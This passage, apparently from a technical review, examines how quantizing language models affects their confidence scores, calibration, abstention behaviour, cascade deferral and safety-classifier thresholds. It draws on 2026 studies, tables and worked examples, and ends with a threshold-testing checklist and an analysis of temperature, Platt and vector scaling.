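That collapse was already present in the 70B original, whose entropy was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reason is unclear. Altering the questions raised the 70B model's AUROC to 0.56 at the lower intensity and 0.60 at the higher, but lowered it for the three smaller models. Ayadi and colleagues report broadly similar trends for the OPT and Qwen3 families, so the 70B model may not explain the whole pattern, but they also compare those models by total bits.

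Their charts also favor 4 bits by showing only the best quantization method at each bit width. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.016. Picking the best of five equally good 4-bit copies could therefore raise the AUROC by as much as 0.02 through luck, an advantage the single 16-bit original doesn't get. The fitted curves also locate the peak only roughly, since each Llama curve has three adjustable coefficients and is fitted to at most four model sizes.

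Ayadi and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to model size. They found that quantizing a model to 4 bits changes its token probabilities only slightly, and a 4-bit model has about twice as many weights as an 8-bit model with the same total bits. Below 4 bits, the probabilities change too much for extra weights to compensate.

### The same model at different precisions

Ayadi and colleagues also compared quantized copies with the original version of the same model. On altered TriviaQA questions, five 4-bit copies of Llama-3-8B were about as accurate as the original, and the GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ copies had a higher AUROC. In an appendix, they compare five 4-bit methods with the originals in all three model families and conclude that the copies often match or beat the originals on calibration and discrimination. The results appear as charts without intervals, so they are better evidence against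 a large loss than for a real gain.

The most accurate quantization method was often not the one whose confidence best separated correct from incorrect answers. On unaltered TriviaQA questions, GPTQ had the highest AUROC of the 4-bit methods for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, but AWQ or HQQ had the highest accuracy.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, give numbers for one model, Llama-3-8B, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They tested it on TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches). The table shows AUROC for semantic entropy and for a score they label MTE, presumably mean token entropy:

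| Dataset | Semantic entropy, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Token entropy, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| BioASQ | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Natural Questions | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

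Each value is uncertain by about 0.05, so even the rise on SQuAD could be due to chance. The choice of score mattered far more than the numerical precision. Semantic entropy from the 4-bit model was a better guide than token entropy from the original model on every dataset.

Dong and colleagues also measured the average accuracy of the answers a system keeps as it discards more and more of its least certain ones. With semantic entropy, this average was 0.005 to 0.013 lower at 4 bits than at 16 on all four datasets. The ranking of answers by certainty was no worse overall, so the likely cause is a small loss of accuracy.

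Their calibration results look stable too, with an average ECE for semantic entropy of 0.19 at 16 bits and 0.18 at 4 bits. But they first rescaled the entropies using the lowest and highest values each model produced on each dataset. If quantization raised every entropy by the same amount, the rescaling would hide the increase, even though a system that rejects answers above a fixed entropy threshold would reject more of them.

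Cacioli's 5-bit test, described earlier, is consistent with this. The average AUROC across his four subjects, weighted by number of questions, was 0.668 for the original and 0.663 for the quantized copy.

Vipulanandan and colleagues report a less reassuring result for plain semantic entropy. They tested eight models with up to 13 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and a set of arithmetic word problems. Their own version of semantic entropy adjusts each answer's probability according to how unstable it appears to be. They report that its ability to detect false answers changed little between 16 and 4 bits, while plain semantic entropy lost more, especially on TriviaQA and SQuAD, as did entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

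Their design makes the size of these losses hard to judge. The main charts show how often each method beat the others at a given precision, so a method could win just as often at 4 bits as at 16 even if every method had become worse. They also changed the set of models for sentence-length answers, testing three at 16 bits but adding two versions of Mistral-7B at 8 and 4 bits. Dong and colleagues found no such loss for plain semantic entropy, but their results cover only one model. A modest loss in some models would be consistent with both studies.

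### When the model states a number

Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found the clearest damage from quantization, in a small model that answers questions about images. Qwen2-VL-2B identified the dish in 100 food photographs by writing one of four listed names, followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. Ferdous repeated the test with 18 degraded versions of the photographs, such as blurred or dark ones. The three models tested were the 2B original, its 4-bit NF4 copy and a 4-bit copy of the 7B model:

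| Measure, averaged over conditions | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Replies with a usable number | 99% | 64% | 100% |

Quantizing the 2B model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points and made its token probabilities much worse at identifying errors. The 4-bit model also left out the confidence number in more than a third of its replies, often writing only the name of the dish. The AUROC of stated confidence rose slightly, but this isn't evidence of improvement because the 4-bit figure covers only the replies that included a number.

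The change in format may also explain part of the drop in token-probability AUROC. For replies in the requested format, Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the dish's name, which came after the word "Answer". For bare replies, the average covered the whole reply, including the first token, which shared probability with "Answer" as a possible opening. A bare reply could therefore get a low score because the model's probability was split between the two formats, even if it strongly favored one dish. Comparing only the images where both versions used the requested format would remove this problem.

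The 2B test is also small, with about ten errors per condition and the same 100 photographs in every condition. Even so, a drop from 0.95 to 0.80 is large enough to be worth checking for when quantizing a model this small.

Ferdous recommends a larger quantized model over a smaller original when memory is limited. The results support that choice within this test, since the 4-bit 7B model did best on every measure and its weights take up about as much memory as the 16-bit 2B model's. But Ferdous didn't test the 7B model at 16 bits, so its high scores don't show that quantization left its confidence unchanged.

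Even in the 2B original, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). Its ECE was only 0.011 because the model stated about 90% nearly every time and was right about 90% of the time. For text models, the stated-confidence results of Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, range from almost no change to a 48% higher Brier score.

A weak stated-confidence signal in a quantized model doesn't show that quantization caused the weakness. For example, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. Models for phones and laptops usually have quantized weights. On factual questions, this model stated an average confidence of 98.8%, with an ECE of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.47.

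Pandey and colleagues did not compare the model with a higher-precision copy, so their audit can't test that explanation. Three other small models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on the same questions, so the weakness isn't specific to Apple's model. Apple's developer interface doesn't expose token probabilities, so outsiders can't check whether the model's internal scores are more informative than the numbers it states.

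### Reasoning models and training for low precision

None of the 2026 studies discussed here isolates how quantization affects a reasoning model's confidence in its final answer. Doing so would require running the same model on the same problems with and without quantization, and measuring how well its confidence predicts its errors in each case.

Patarlapalli and Avvaru (2026), in *BitCal-TTS*, study a related question but don't include the original, unquantized model. Their system stops a model's step-by-step reasoning once its confidence is high enough. It calculates confidence from token entropy and two measures of how settled the text is. They argue that 4-bit quantization makes such systems stop too early. To correct for this, they multiply the confidence by 0.85 and make the model continue for at least 32 tokens after it first marks a final answer.

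The comparison version runs the same 4-bit model but treats it as if it had 16-bit weights. It multiplies the confidence by 1.05 and can stop as soon as the answer marker appears. The experiment therefore compares a cautious stopping rule with a less cautious one. With the cautious rule, a 7B model solved 45 of 54 math problems instead of 43, and a 14B model solved 30 of 35 instead of 29. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and a cautious rule might help the 16-bit originals just as much.

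*RATIO* compares quantized and original reasoning models directly, but for a different purpose. It looks at problems that the original model solves and the quantized model fails, and finds tokens whose probabilities quantization raises more in those failures than in problems both models solve. This may help explain why a solution went wrong, but it doesn't test whether low confidence would have warned of the failure.

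The closest evidence on models trained to work at low precision comes from an appendix by Ayadi and colleagues. They made 4-bit and 2-bit versions of three Llama models with EfficientQAT, which trains a model's weights with quantization in place and then tunes the quantization settings. The 2-bit versions were more accurate and more reliable than those made without such training, but less so than models with more bits per weight. These results also appear as trends over total bits, so they don't show how much of an original model's confidence such training preserves.

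## Confidence thresholds and abstention after quantization

A confidence threshold chosen on the original model may let through more or fewer answers after quantization, and more of those answers may be wrong. A new threshold solves the problem if quantization shifts the scores but keeps their order, but not if it scrambles the order. In the clearest measurement, 4-bit models judged whether a passage answers a question. When the models were quantized with a generic sample, the share of questions they judged answerable changed by an average of 23 percentage points.

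### Error against answer rate

Two numbers describe a system that sometimes abstains: the share of questions it answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. Papers often call these "coverage" and "selective risk".

Here is what two thresholds do in the ten-answer example from earlier:

| Model | Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Answer rate | Error among answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
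| Original | 0.65 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| X | 0.65 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Y | 0.65 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| X | 0.80 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Y | 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.65, both quantized copies answer all ten questions, including the five on which the original abstained. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes Y answer the same five questions as the original. X still answers all ten, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, so any threshold makes it answer either all the questions or none.

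Lowering the threshold in steps and recording the error and answer rate at each step produces a curve. The original model's curve has two points, 20% error at a 50% answer rate and 30% error at 100%. Y has the same curve because it ranks the answers in the same order, so quantization only changed where on the curve a threshold of 0.65 falls. X's curve has one point, 30% error at a 100% answer rate. Picking five of X's answers at random would also give 30% error on average, so abstaining does not reduce X's error.

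A model that decides when to decline without using an adjustable threshold has only one answer rate and one corresponding error rate. To compare such a model with a threshold system, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold so that both have the same answer rate, then compares their errors. The same method can compare an original model with its quantized copy.

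The best point on the curve depends on the cost of an error. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − t on average, so answering pays only if p is above t. The average score per question is

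answer rate × (1 − error among answered − t)

With t = 0.65, the original model scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.65) = 0.075 per question. X and Y score 0.05 at the old threshold, a third less. Raising Y's threshold to 0.8 brings its score back to 0.075, but no threshold raises X's score above 0.05.

### Which answers cross the threshold

A small shift affects only the answers near the threshold. In the earlier example of margins shrinking by 10%, a system with a threshold of 0.8 would drop only the answers between 0.80 and 0.82, which may be very few or a great many. On HellaSwag, where four original models had an average confidence of 96% to 97%, a small shift could greatly change how many answers pass a threshold in that range.

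Noise moves answers across the threshold in both directions. With random shifts of 0.4 in log-odds, answers that started between 0.73 and 0.80 can rise above 0.8, and answers that started between 0.80 and 0.86 can fall below it. The answer rate might not change at all, but that doesn't prove that the threshold still works. If the original model was well calibrated, the newly accepted answers are less likely to be right than the newly rejected ones.

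The overall share of decisions that quantization changes can be lower than the share it changes near a cut-off. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that, in a test of image classifiers, quantizing to 6 bits changed 3.4% of all decisions but 16.9% of those closest to the boundary between classes.

### An unchanged cut-off on SQuAD2

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of keeping the same threshold after quantization. In the earlier answerability test, eight models classified each of 1,000 SQuAD2 questions as "answerable" or "unanswerable" from its passage. Picking the more probable of the two labels is the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to the probability of "answerable".

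Models quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, using WikiText as the quantization sample, made the same decision as the originals on 74% of questions. The absolute change in the share of questions they classified as answerable averaged 23 points. With C4, another generic sample, agreement was 76% and the average change was 20 points. With quiz questions, agreement was 83% and the average change was 14 points. With a sample made up mostly of questions that were nearly tied for the original model, the figures were 85% and 10 points.

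Most of the changes within each model went in the same direction. With WikiText, about 26% of decisions changed and the answerable share moved by 23 points, so on average about 24 points of change went one way and only 1 or 2 went the other. Noise around the cut-off would usually produce a more even split. A consistent shift is easier to correct, so a new cut-off might recover many of the original decisions, but Yang and colleagues don't report one fitted to match the original model's answer rate.

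One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounts for a large part of the average. Yang and colleagues report averages with and without it for eight quantization samples, but not for WikiText. These averages imply that, with each of the eight samples, quantization moved the model's answerable share by 73 to 86 points and reversed most of its decisions, so the quantized model agreed with the original on only 13% to 24% of questions.

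If the 1B model moved as far with WikiText, it contributed 9 to 11 of the 23 points, and the other seven models moved by 14 to 15 points on average. Even if it moved by the maximum of 100 points, the others must have averaged at least 11.7, so the drift does not come only from one broken model.

For Llama-3.1-8B quantized with WikiText, Yang and colleagues compared the distributions of the "answerable" probability before and after quantization. Turning one distribution into the other would take an average move of 0.33 for questions that have an answer in the passage and 0.11 for those that don't. The distributions for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B also shifted. Even with the best quantization sample, the direction and size of the remaining shift depended on the model, so a correction worked out for one model may not suit another.

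AWQ was less sensitive to the sample. It agreed with the original models on 85% of SQuAD2 decisions when the sample came from WikiText and 84% when it came from quiz questions. This fits its designers' argument that AWQ depends less on the choice of text, although Yang and colleagues don't report how much its answer rate changed.

### The cost of a new threshold

Choosing a new threshold can keep errors down, but the system may answer fewer questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on ARC-Challenge. At each precision they chose the loosest threshold that kept a cautious estimate of the error among answered questions below 10%:

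| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit | Answer rate, 16-bit | Answer rate, 8-bit | Answer rate, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 81.3% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 79.3% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% | 74.1% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 5.8% |

Average error among answered questions stayed at 7% or below in every case. At 4 bits, though, the share of questions answered fell by 8 to 9 percentage points for Qwen and Llama, and Gemma answered almost none.

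Salem and colleagues attribute Gemma's drop to more uncertain scores after 4-bit quantization. That can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold chosen again at 4 bits would shift with a uniform rise in uncertainty. Gemma must have made more errors, ranked its answers less well, or both. Its 5.8% is an average over 500 trials, probably including many in which no threshold met the limit and the system answered nothing.

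Salem and colleagues didn't try the 16-bit threshold on the 4-bit models, so their results don't show how much choosing a new threshold helps after quantization. They did reuse a threshold after changing the prompt to make Qwen3-4B reason step by step. Error among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, even though the answer rate fell from 86.9% to 67.4%. Choosing a new threshold lowered the error to 6.7% but also lowered the answer rate to 36.0%. They recommend choosing the threshold again whenever the precision changes.

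A new threshold may also work for free-text answers, since several 4-bit copies in Ayadi and colleagues' tests ranked answers as well as the original model did.

### When the model itself declines

A developer can inspect and change a confidence threshold, but has no separate number to adjust when the model itself declines to answer by writing "I don't know" or choosing an "unknown" option.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores a model gives to possible first tokens just before it replies. It took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin a phrase such as "don't know". In ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the sign of this difference matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The model's own abstention therefore works much like a confidence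 threshold, with the cutoff at a difference of zero. If quantization shifts the difference, replies for which it is close to zero should change first, but the paper didn't test quantized models.

Confidence also helps predict when a model declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first recorded an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence without letting it abstain, then told it to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold. Adding the recorded confidence to the threshold and question difficulty improved predictions of when the model abstained. Much of the behavior remained unexplained, so a team can't infer a quantized model's willingness to abstain from its confidence alone.

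Two studies measured models' willingness to abstain directly, and both offered "unknown" as an answer option. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini 12,148 of BBQ's unanswerable questions about two people, for which "unknown" is always the right answer. Each model answered every question at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. On average, the models chose "unknown" 76.4% of the time at 16 bits and 63.1% at 3 bits, and all three chose it less often with each reduction in bits.

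In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, the answers that replaced "unknown" after quantization split almost evenly between the stereotyped person and the other person. They argue that the models fell back on stereotypes, but the even split looks more like guessing. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers named the other person, so those must have risen by about as much, from roughly 6% to 13%.

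The effect was much smaller at 4 bits. Rath and Maliakkal looked at questions where the original model never gave the stereotyped answer in five tries. The 4-bit copies gave it at least once on 2.2% to 5.6% of these questions, compared with 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits. Some of these changes could come from random sampling, but the share was at most 0.9% at 8 bits, so chance probably explains little of the 4-bit result. Confident abstentions may be even less likely to change. In one dataset where the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, Hua and colleagues saw under 1% of answers change.

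Quantization can also make a model decline to answer more often. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, used all of BBQ, including the questions whose context contains the answer. Choosing "unknown" on those questions is over-abstention, which they could therefore separate from proper abstention. They tested ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 families, each in five quantized formats and with five prompt wordings.

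SmolLM2 1.7B changed the most, in an 8-bit format that also rounds the layers' inputs. Over-abstention rose by 16.0 points and proper abstention by 11.3, so the share of all questions on which the model chose "unknown" rose by about 27 points. Accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%, because the extra proper abstentions counted as right answers and offset a loss of about the same size on questions the model should have answered.

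Qwen3 1.7B, by contrast, over-abstained less at 4 bits under all five prompts. Over-abstention moved in the same direction with every prompt in only 13 of the 50 combinations of model and format. If each direction were a coin toss, about 3 of the 50 would have done so, which suggests that quantization had some real effects. In most combinations, though, a test with one prompt could have led to the wrong conclusion about the direction.

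Offering an "unknown" option can itself cause abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the option from questions where models had chosen it. The models then answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A change in abstention after quantization may therefore partly reflect a stronger or weaker bias toward that option. These two studies of quantized models also do not show how often such a model says "I don't know" unprompted in free text.

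### What a shift does in each use

The harm depends on how the system uses the score. For a safety classifier, the score is the probability that a text is unsafe. In the other two uses, it is confidence in an answer.

| Use | Scores shift up | Scores shift down | Evidence after quantization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering or declining | The system gives more wrong answers | The system withholds more right answers | Measured for SQuAD2 decisions and an offered "unknown"; inferred for other thresholds |
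| Passing a question to a larger model or a person | The small model keeps more questions it gets wrong | The larger model or person gets more questions than necessary | Inferred |
| Blocking unsafe text | The system blocks more harmless text | The system lets more harmful text through | Inferred |

In the ten-answer example, suppose a person reviews every question the model doesn't answer. At a threshold of 0.65, the original model abstains on five questions, two of which it would have answered incorrectly. X and Y answer all ten questions, so the reviewer never sees those two errors.

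A downward shift in confidence mainly increases the computing power used. *Gatekeeper* (2025) gives the example of a small model that uses 20% as much computing power as the large one. If the small model tries every question and passes 30% to the large model, the pair uses 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 times the computing power needed to send every question to the large model. If lower confidence makes the small model pass on 50%, that rises to 0.7, and at 80% the pair saves nothing. Quantization also reduces the computing power needed to run the small model, which would offset a little of this increase.

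Passing a question to a larger model helps only if the larger model is more likely to get it right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) reports that using the small model's confidence alone often works well, but proves that the best rule for two models depends on the confidence of both. A team should therefore measure the errors of the whole system, including those in the larger model's answers.

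How a loss of confidence affects a safety classifier depends on the cut-off. Shrinking the margins moves every score toward 0.5, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.9 lets through some texts that the original would have blocked, while one with a cut-off of 0.1 blocks some that the original would have allowed. With a cut-off of exactly 0.5, shrinkage alone changes no decisions.

Some classifiers already miss unsafe prompts much more often than they wrongly flag safe ones, which makes a downward shift more worrying. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) includes results for the unquantized Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On the five prompt sets for which both error rates are available, the model missed 18% to 50% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2% to 9% of the safe ones.

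A 4-bit classifier can still perform well. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that its 4-bit model balances misses and false alarms better in English than the 16-bit 1B version, and wrongly flags a smaller share of texts. But the 4-bit model is seven times smaller, and going from 16 to 4 bits can shrink a model by a factor of at most four. Its developers must have changed more than the precision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantization or show whether a threshold chosen for the 16-bit model would still work.

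### Testing a threshold before deployment

A team can check a threshold in six steps:

1. Collect questions from the system's real traffic, including some it should decline, and find the correct answers to as many as possible. Public test questions may not be a good substitute. Terven and colleagues fitted their confidence scores on trivia questions. When they used the same fit on real Google searches, their systems scored worse than one that never answers.

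2. Run the original model and the exact quantized copy that will go into use, with the same prompt and the same way of computing confidence. Apply the old threshold to both, then compare the answer rates and count how many questions crossed in each direction. This step doesn't need the correct answers.

3. On the questions with known answers, draw both curves of error against answer rate. If the curves are close, the quantized model needs at most a new threshold. If its error is higher at every answer rate, it may still meet the error limit by answering less often, but a new threshold won't restore the original performance.

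4. Choose any new threshold on half of these questions and test it on the other half. The test needs enough answered questions to be convincing. Showing with 95% confidence that the error is below 10% takes at least 29 answered questions with no errors, or 100 with no more than 4. For a limit of 5%, it takes at least 59 with no errors.

5. If the model can decline by itself, try several wordings of the prompt. Count proper abstentions and over-abstentions separately, because they can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

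6. Repeat the test after any change to the precision, the quantization method, the quantization sample or the prompt.

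## Restoring or preserving the original model's confidence

Rescaling a quantized model's confidence takes little compute and can correct scores that are too high or too low overall. It can't recover an answer that quantization changed, and it does little to make confidence scores better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Averaging predictions over different orders of the answer options, retraining the model or storing it in more bits can do both, but these methods require more compute or memory.

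Some repairs aim to make confidence match accuracy, and others aim to make the quantized model match the original. A repair that improves one match can worsen the other.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every option's score by the same positive number, T, before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(s_K / T)]

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. The method comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). To fit T, a team runs the quantized model on questions with known answers and chooses the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood, as the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes. These questions should be separate from the ones used to test the result.

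Temperature scaling never changes the chosen option, so accuracy and agreement with the original model stay the same. If s₁ is larger than s₂, then s₁ / T is larger than s₂ / T for any positive T. The exponential keeps that order, and so does dividing by the denominator that all the options share. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) includes a version of this proof.

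In the ten-answer example, quantized copy X gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 and got 70% right. Setting T = 2.59 changes every 0.9 to 0.7 and lowers ECE from 0.20 to 0. Quantized copy Y gave five answers a confidence of 0.9 and got 80% of them right, and gave the other five 0.7 and got 60% right. The best single temperature for Y is about 1.66, which changes its scores to 0.79 and 0.63 and lowers ECE from 0.10 to 0.02. A small error remains because the two groups need slightly different temperatures.

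### What rescaling can't improve

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves a more general limit. Applying a strictly increasing function to a model's confidence scores changes neither the available combinations of error and answer rate nor the AUROC. The function preserves the order of the scores, so any threshold on the new scores selects the same answers as a matching threshold on the old ones.

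This kind of recalibration can still help a team choose a threshold based on the error rate it will accept, because answers given with 0.9 confidence will be correct about 90% of the time. But if a quantized model makes more errors than the original at every answer rate, this recalibration won't eliminate the difference.

The proof covers a single confidence score for each answer. With three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, because confidence also depends on the scores of the options the model didn't choose. For example, one question might have scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 and another 1.8, 0, −9 and −9. Their top probabilities are 0.87 and 0.86 at T = 1 but 0.60 and 0.71 at T = 2, so the second question then ranks higher. Such changes could slightly raise or lower AUROC, which the fit doesn't optimize.

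Shen tested recalibration on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, all in Ollama's default quantized formats. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The study included no 16-bit versions for comparison, so the results show how well recalibration works on quantized models but not how much of the calibration error came from quantization.

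Temperature scaling often failed on these stated scores. For a single score, it divides the log-odds by T. The log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large T is. If a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, its ECE can't fall below 0.5 minus its accuracy. This happened in 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE couldn't fall below 0.276, and after temperature scaling it was 0.283.

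Platt scaling removes this floor by adding an offset b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.687 before recalibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Platt scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence as long as its slope, a, is positive, which it was in all 22 combinations. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reached a similar ECE but reduced 20 distinct confidence levels to 5 on average, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from.

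Llama3.2-3B was well calibrated on TruthfulQA with Platt scaling, reaching an ECE of 0.036, but its scores were uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

The best temperature also varied with the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. In the 14 combinations where temperature scaling could work, fitting a separate temperature for each gave an average ECE of 0.072, compared with 0.157 for one shared temperature. A team should therefore fit the correction on the quantized model's own answers to the kind of question it will be used for, rather than reuse one from the original model.

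### A comparison with an uncorrected original

Yang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their 4-bit models on each benchmark. Before rescaling, the quantized models' ECE on the six benchmarks where every question has an answer was 0.2 to 1.5 points higher than the original models', depending on the quantized version. Afterward, it was 4.8 to 5.6 points lower.

Yang and colleagues appear to have compared rescaled 4-bit models with original models that had not been rescaled. Temperature scaling removed about 6 points of ECE, but quantization had added at most 1.5, so most of what scaling removed was overconfidence that the original models already had. Rescaling would probably have improved the original models too, so the comparison doesn't show that a rescaled 4-bit model is better calibrated than a rescaled original.

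The paper also describes fitting the temperature "per evaluation setting", which suggests that the same questions were used for both fitting and testing. Because the method fits just one number, this overlap would probably make the results look only slightly better. A fair test would fit separate temperatures for the original and quantized models on one set of questions and compare the models' errors on another.

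### Matching the original without labels

A temperature that improves calibration can move a model further from the original. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, an adaptive form of temperature scaling raised the average JSD relative to the original from 0.032 to 0.045 and margin drift from 0.15 to 0.24. This is worse for software that depends on the original's scores, even if the new scores are more accurate.

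A team can instead choose the temperature that brings the quantized model's probabilities closest to the original's. If quantization shrank every margin between logits by 10%, a temperature of 0.9 would restore the original margins. This requires both models' probabilities for the same text, but no labeled answers.

For text generation, *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) fits the temperature together with top-p, a setting that discards the least likely tokens, to minimize the KL divergence between the quantized and original models. In a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, quantization left the most likely token unchanged at most positions but spread the probabilities out, so a lower temperature usually gave the best match. The few positions where the most likely token changed accounted for most of the divergence. There, a higher temperature was usually better because it gave some probability back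 to the original model's most likely token.

A single temperature has to compromise between the changed and unchanged tokens. With the main measure, the fit favors the changed tokens and gives a higher temperature. A team that fits option probabilities this way should check the effect on unchanged answers, since a few changed ones could lower confidence in all the others.

Athmaram and colleagues also used the original model's probabilities to choose the best settings for each token, which isn't possible in normal use. This removed 84% of the divergence at a common temperature setting, but the changed rankings remained.

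The fitted settings raised the 3-bit model's accuracy on a math test from 24% to 51%. The model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, and the higher temperature helped it avoid repetitive loops. A model that always picks the most probable option from a list would not get this benefit.

### Flexible recalibration

A more flexible method can change the chosen option. Vector scaling gives each option's score its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling also mixes the scores of different options. Yang and colleagues applied several such methods to their quantized models. These are averages for the six benchmarks:

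| Recalibration | Accuracy | Agreement with the original | JSD from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.032 |
| Adaptive temperature | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.045 |
| Option bias only | 69.9% | 81.5% | 0.033 |
| Vector scaling | 70.3% | 77.7% | 0.052 |
| Matrix scaling | 69.9% | 77.2% | 0.055 |

The original models were right on 72.3% of these questions, so vector scaling recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But the scaled models matched the originals' answers less often than they had before scaling. The additional questions they got right were often ones the originals had gotten wrong.

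Yang and colleagues use a small example to show that matching the original model's probabilities can conflict with fitting the answer key. The original model gives two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the quantized model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, and the second option is correct. Restoring the original model's choice would make the answer wrong. Raising the second option's probability to 0.90 would fit the answer key better but move the probabilities even further from the original's.

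On the other three benchmarks, vector scaling raised average accuracy much more, from 62.0% to 79.9%. This gain may be partly an artifact. One of the three is TruthfulQA, and Shen found that a common version of it lists the correct option first in all 817 questions. Yang and colleagues also used 817 questions and don't mention shuffling the options. If they used that version unshuffled, a method with a separate offset for each position could score 100% by learning to pick the first option. An increase from about 50% to 100% on TruthfulQA alone would raise the three-benchmark average by about 17 points, nearly the whole 17.9-point gain.

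### Soft-prompt tuning

Zhong and colleagues trained their quantized models to judge their answers better without changing any weights. They placed 256 "soft tokens" before the model's input. Each is a list of numbers in the same form the model uses for words, but training can set the numbers to any value. For training, they used up to 4,000 examples each from ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, along with the models' own answers and whether those answers were right.

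After tuning, 38 of 48 error measurements were lower. Half of the 48 use UBCE, which can fall when a model becomes more overconfident, but the Brier score fell just as often, in 19 of 24 measurements. Mistral-7B improved on every measurement, and its Brier scores fell by 26% to 44%.

For Qwen2.5-7B, UBCE rose by 40% to 53% when confidence came from P(True). This may not be harmful, because UBCE can also rise when an overconfident model becomes better calibrated. That may have happened in the GPTQ version of Qwen, whose Brier scores fell by 10% and 15% in the same tests. In the bitsandbytes version, Brier scores rose by 3% and 5%, so the tuning improved neither measure.

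Zhong and colleagues report that their soft prompts beat temperature scaling and isotonic regression on every measure for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge. In their table, however, temperature scaling has the better Brier score for stated confidence in the bitsandbytes version, at 0.251 compared with 0.286 for soft prompts.

Temperature scaling was also a weak baseline here. Its Brier scores were all about 0.25 and its UBCE was 0.499, as they would be if the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. The floor that Shen describes would explain this if the model was right on fewer than half of the pooled answers but confident in most of them. Platt scaling would have been a more informative comparison.

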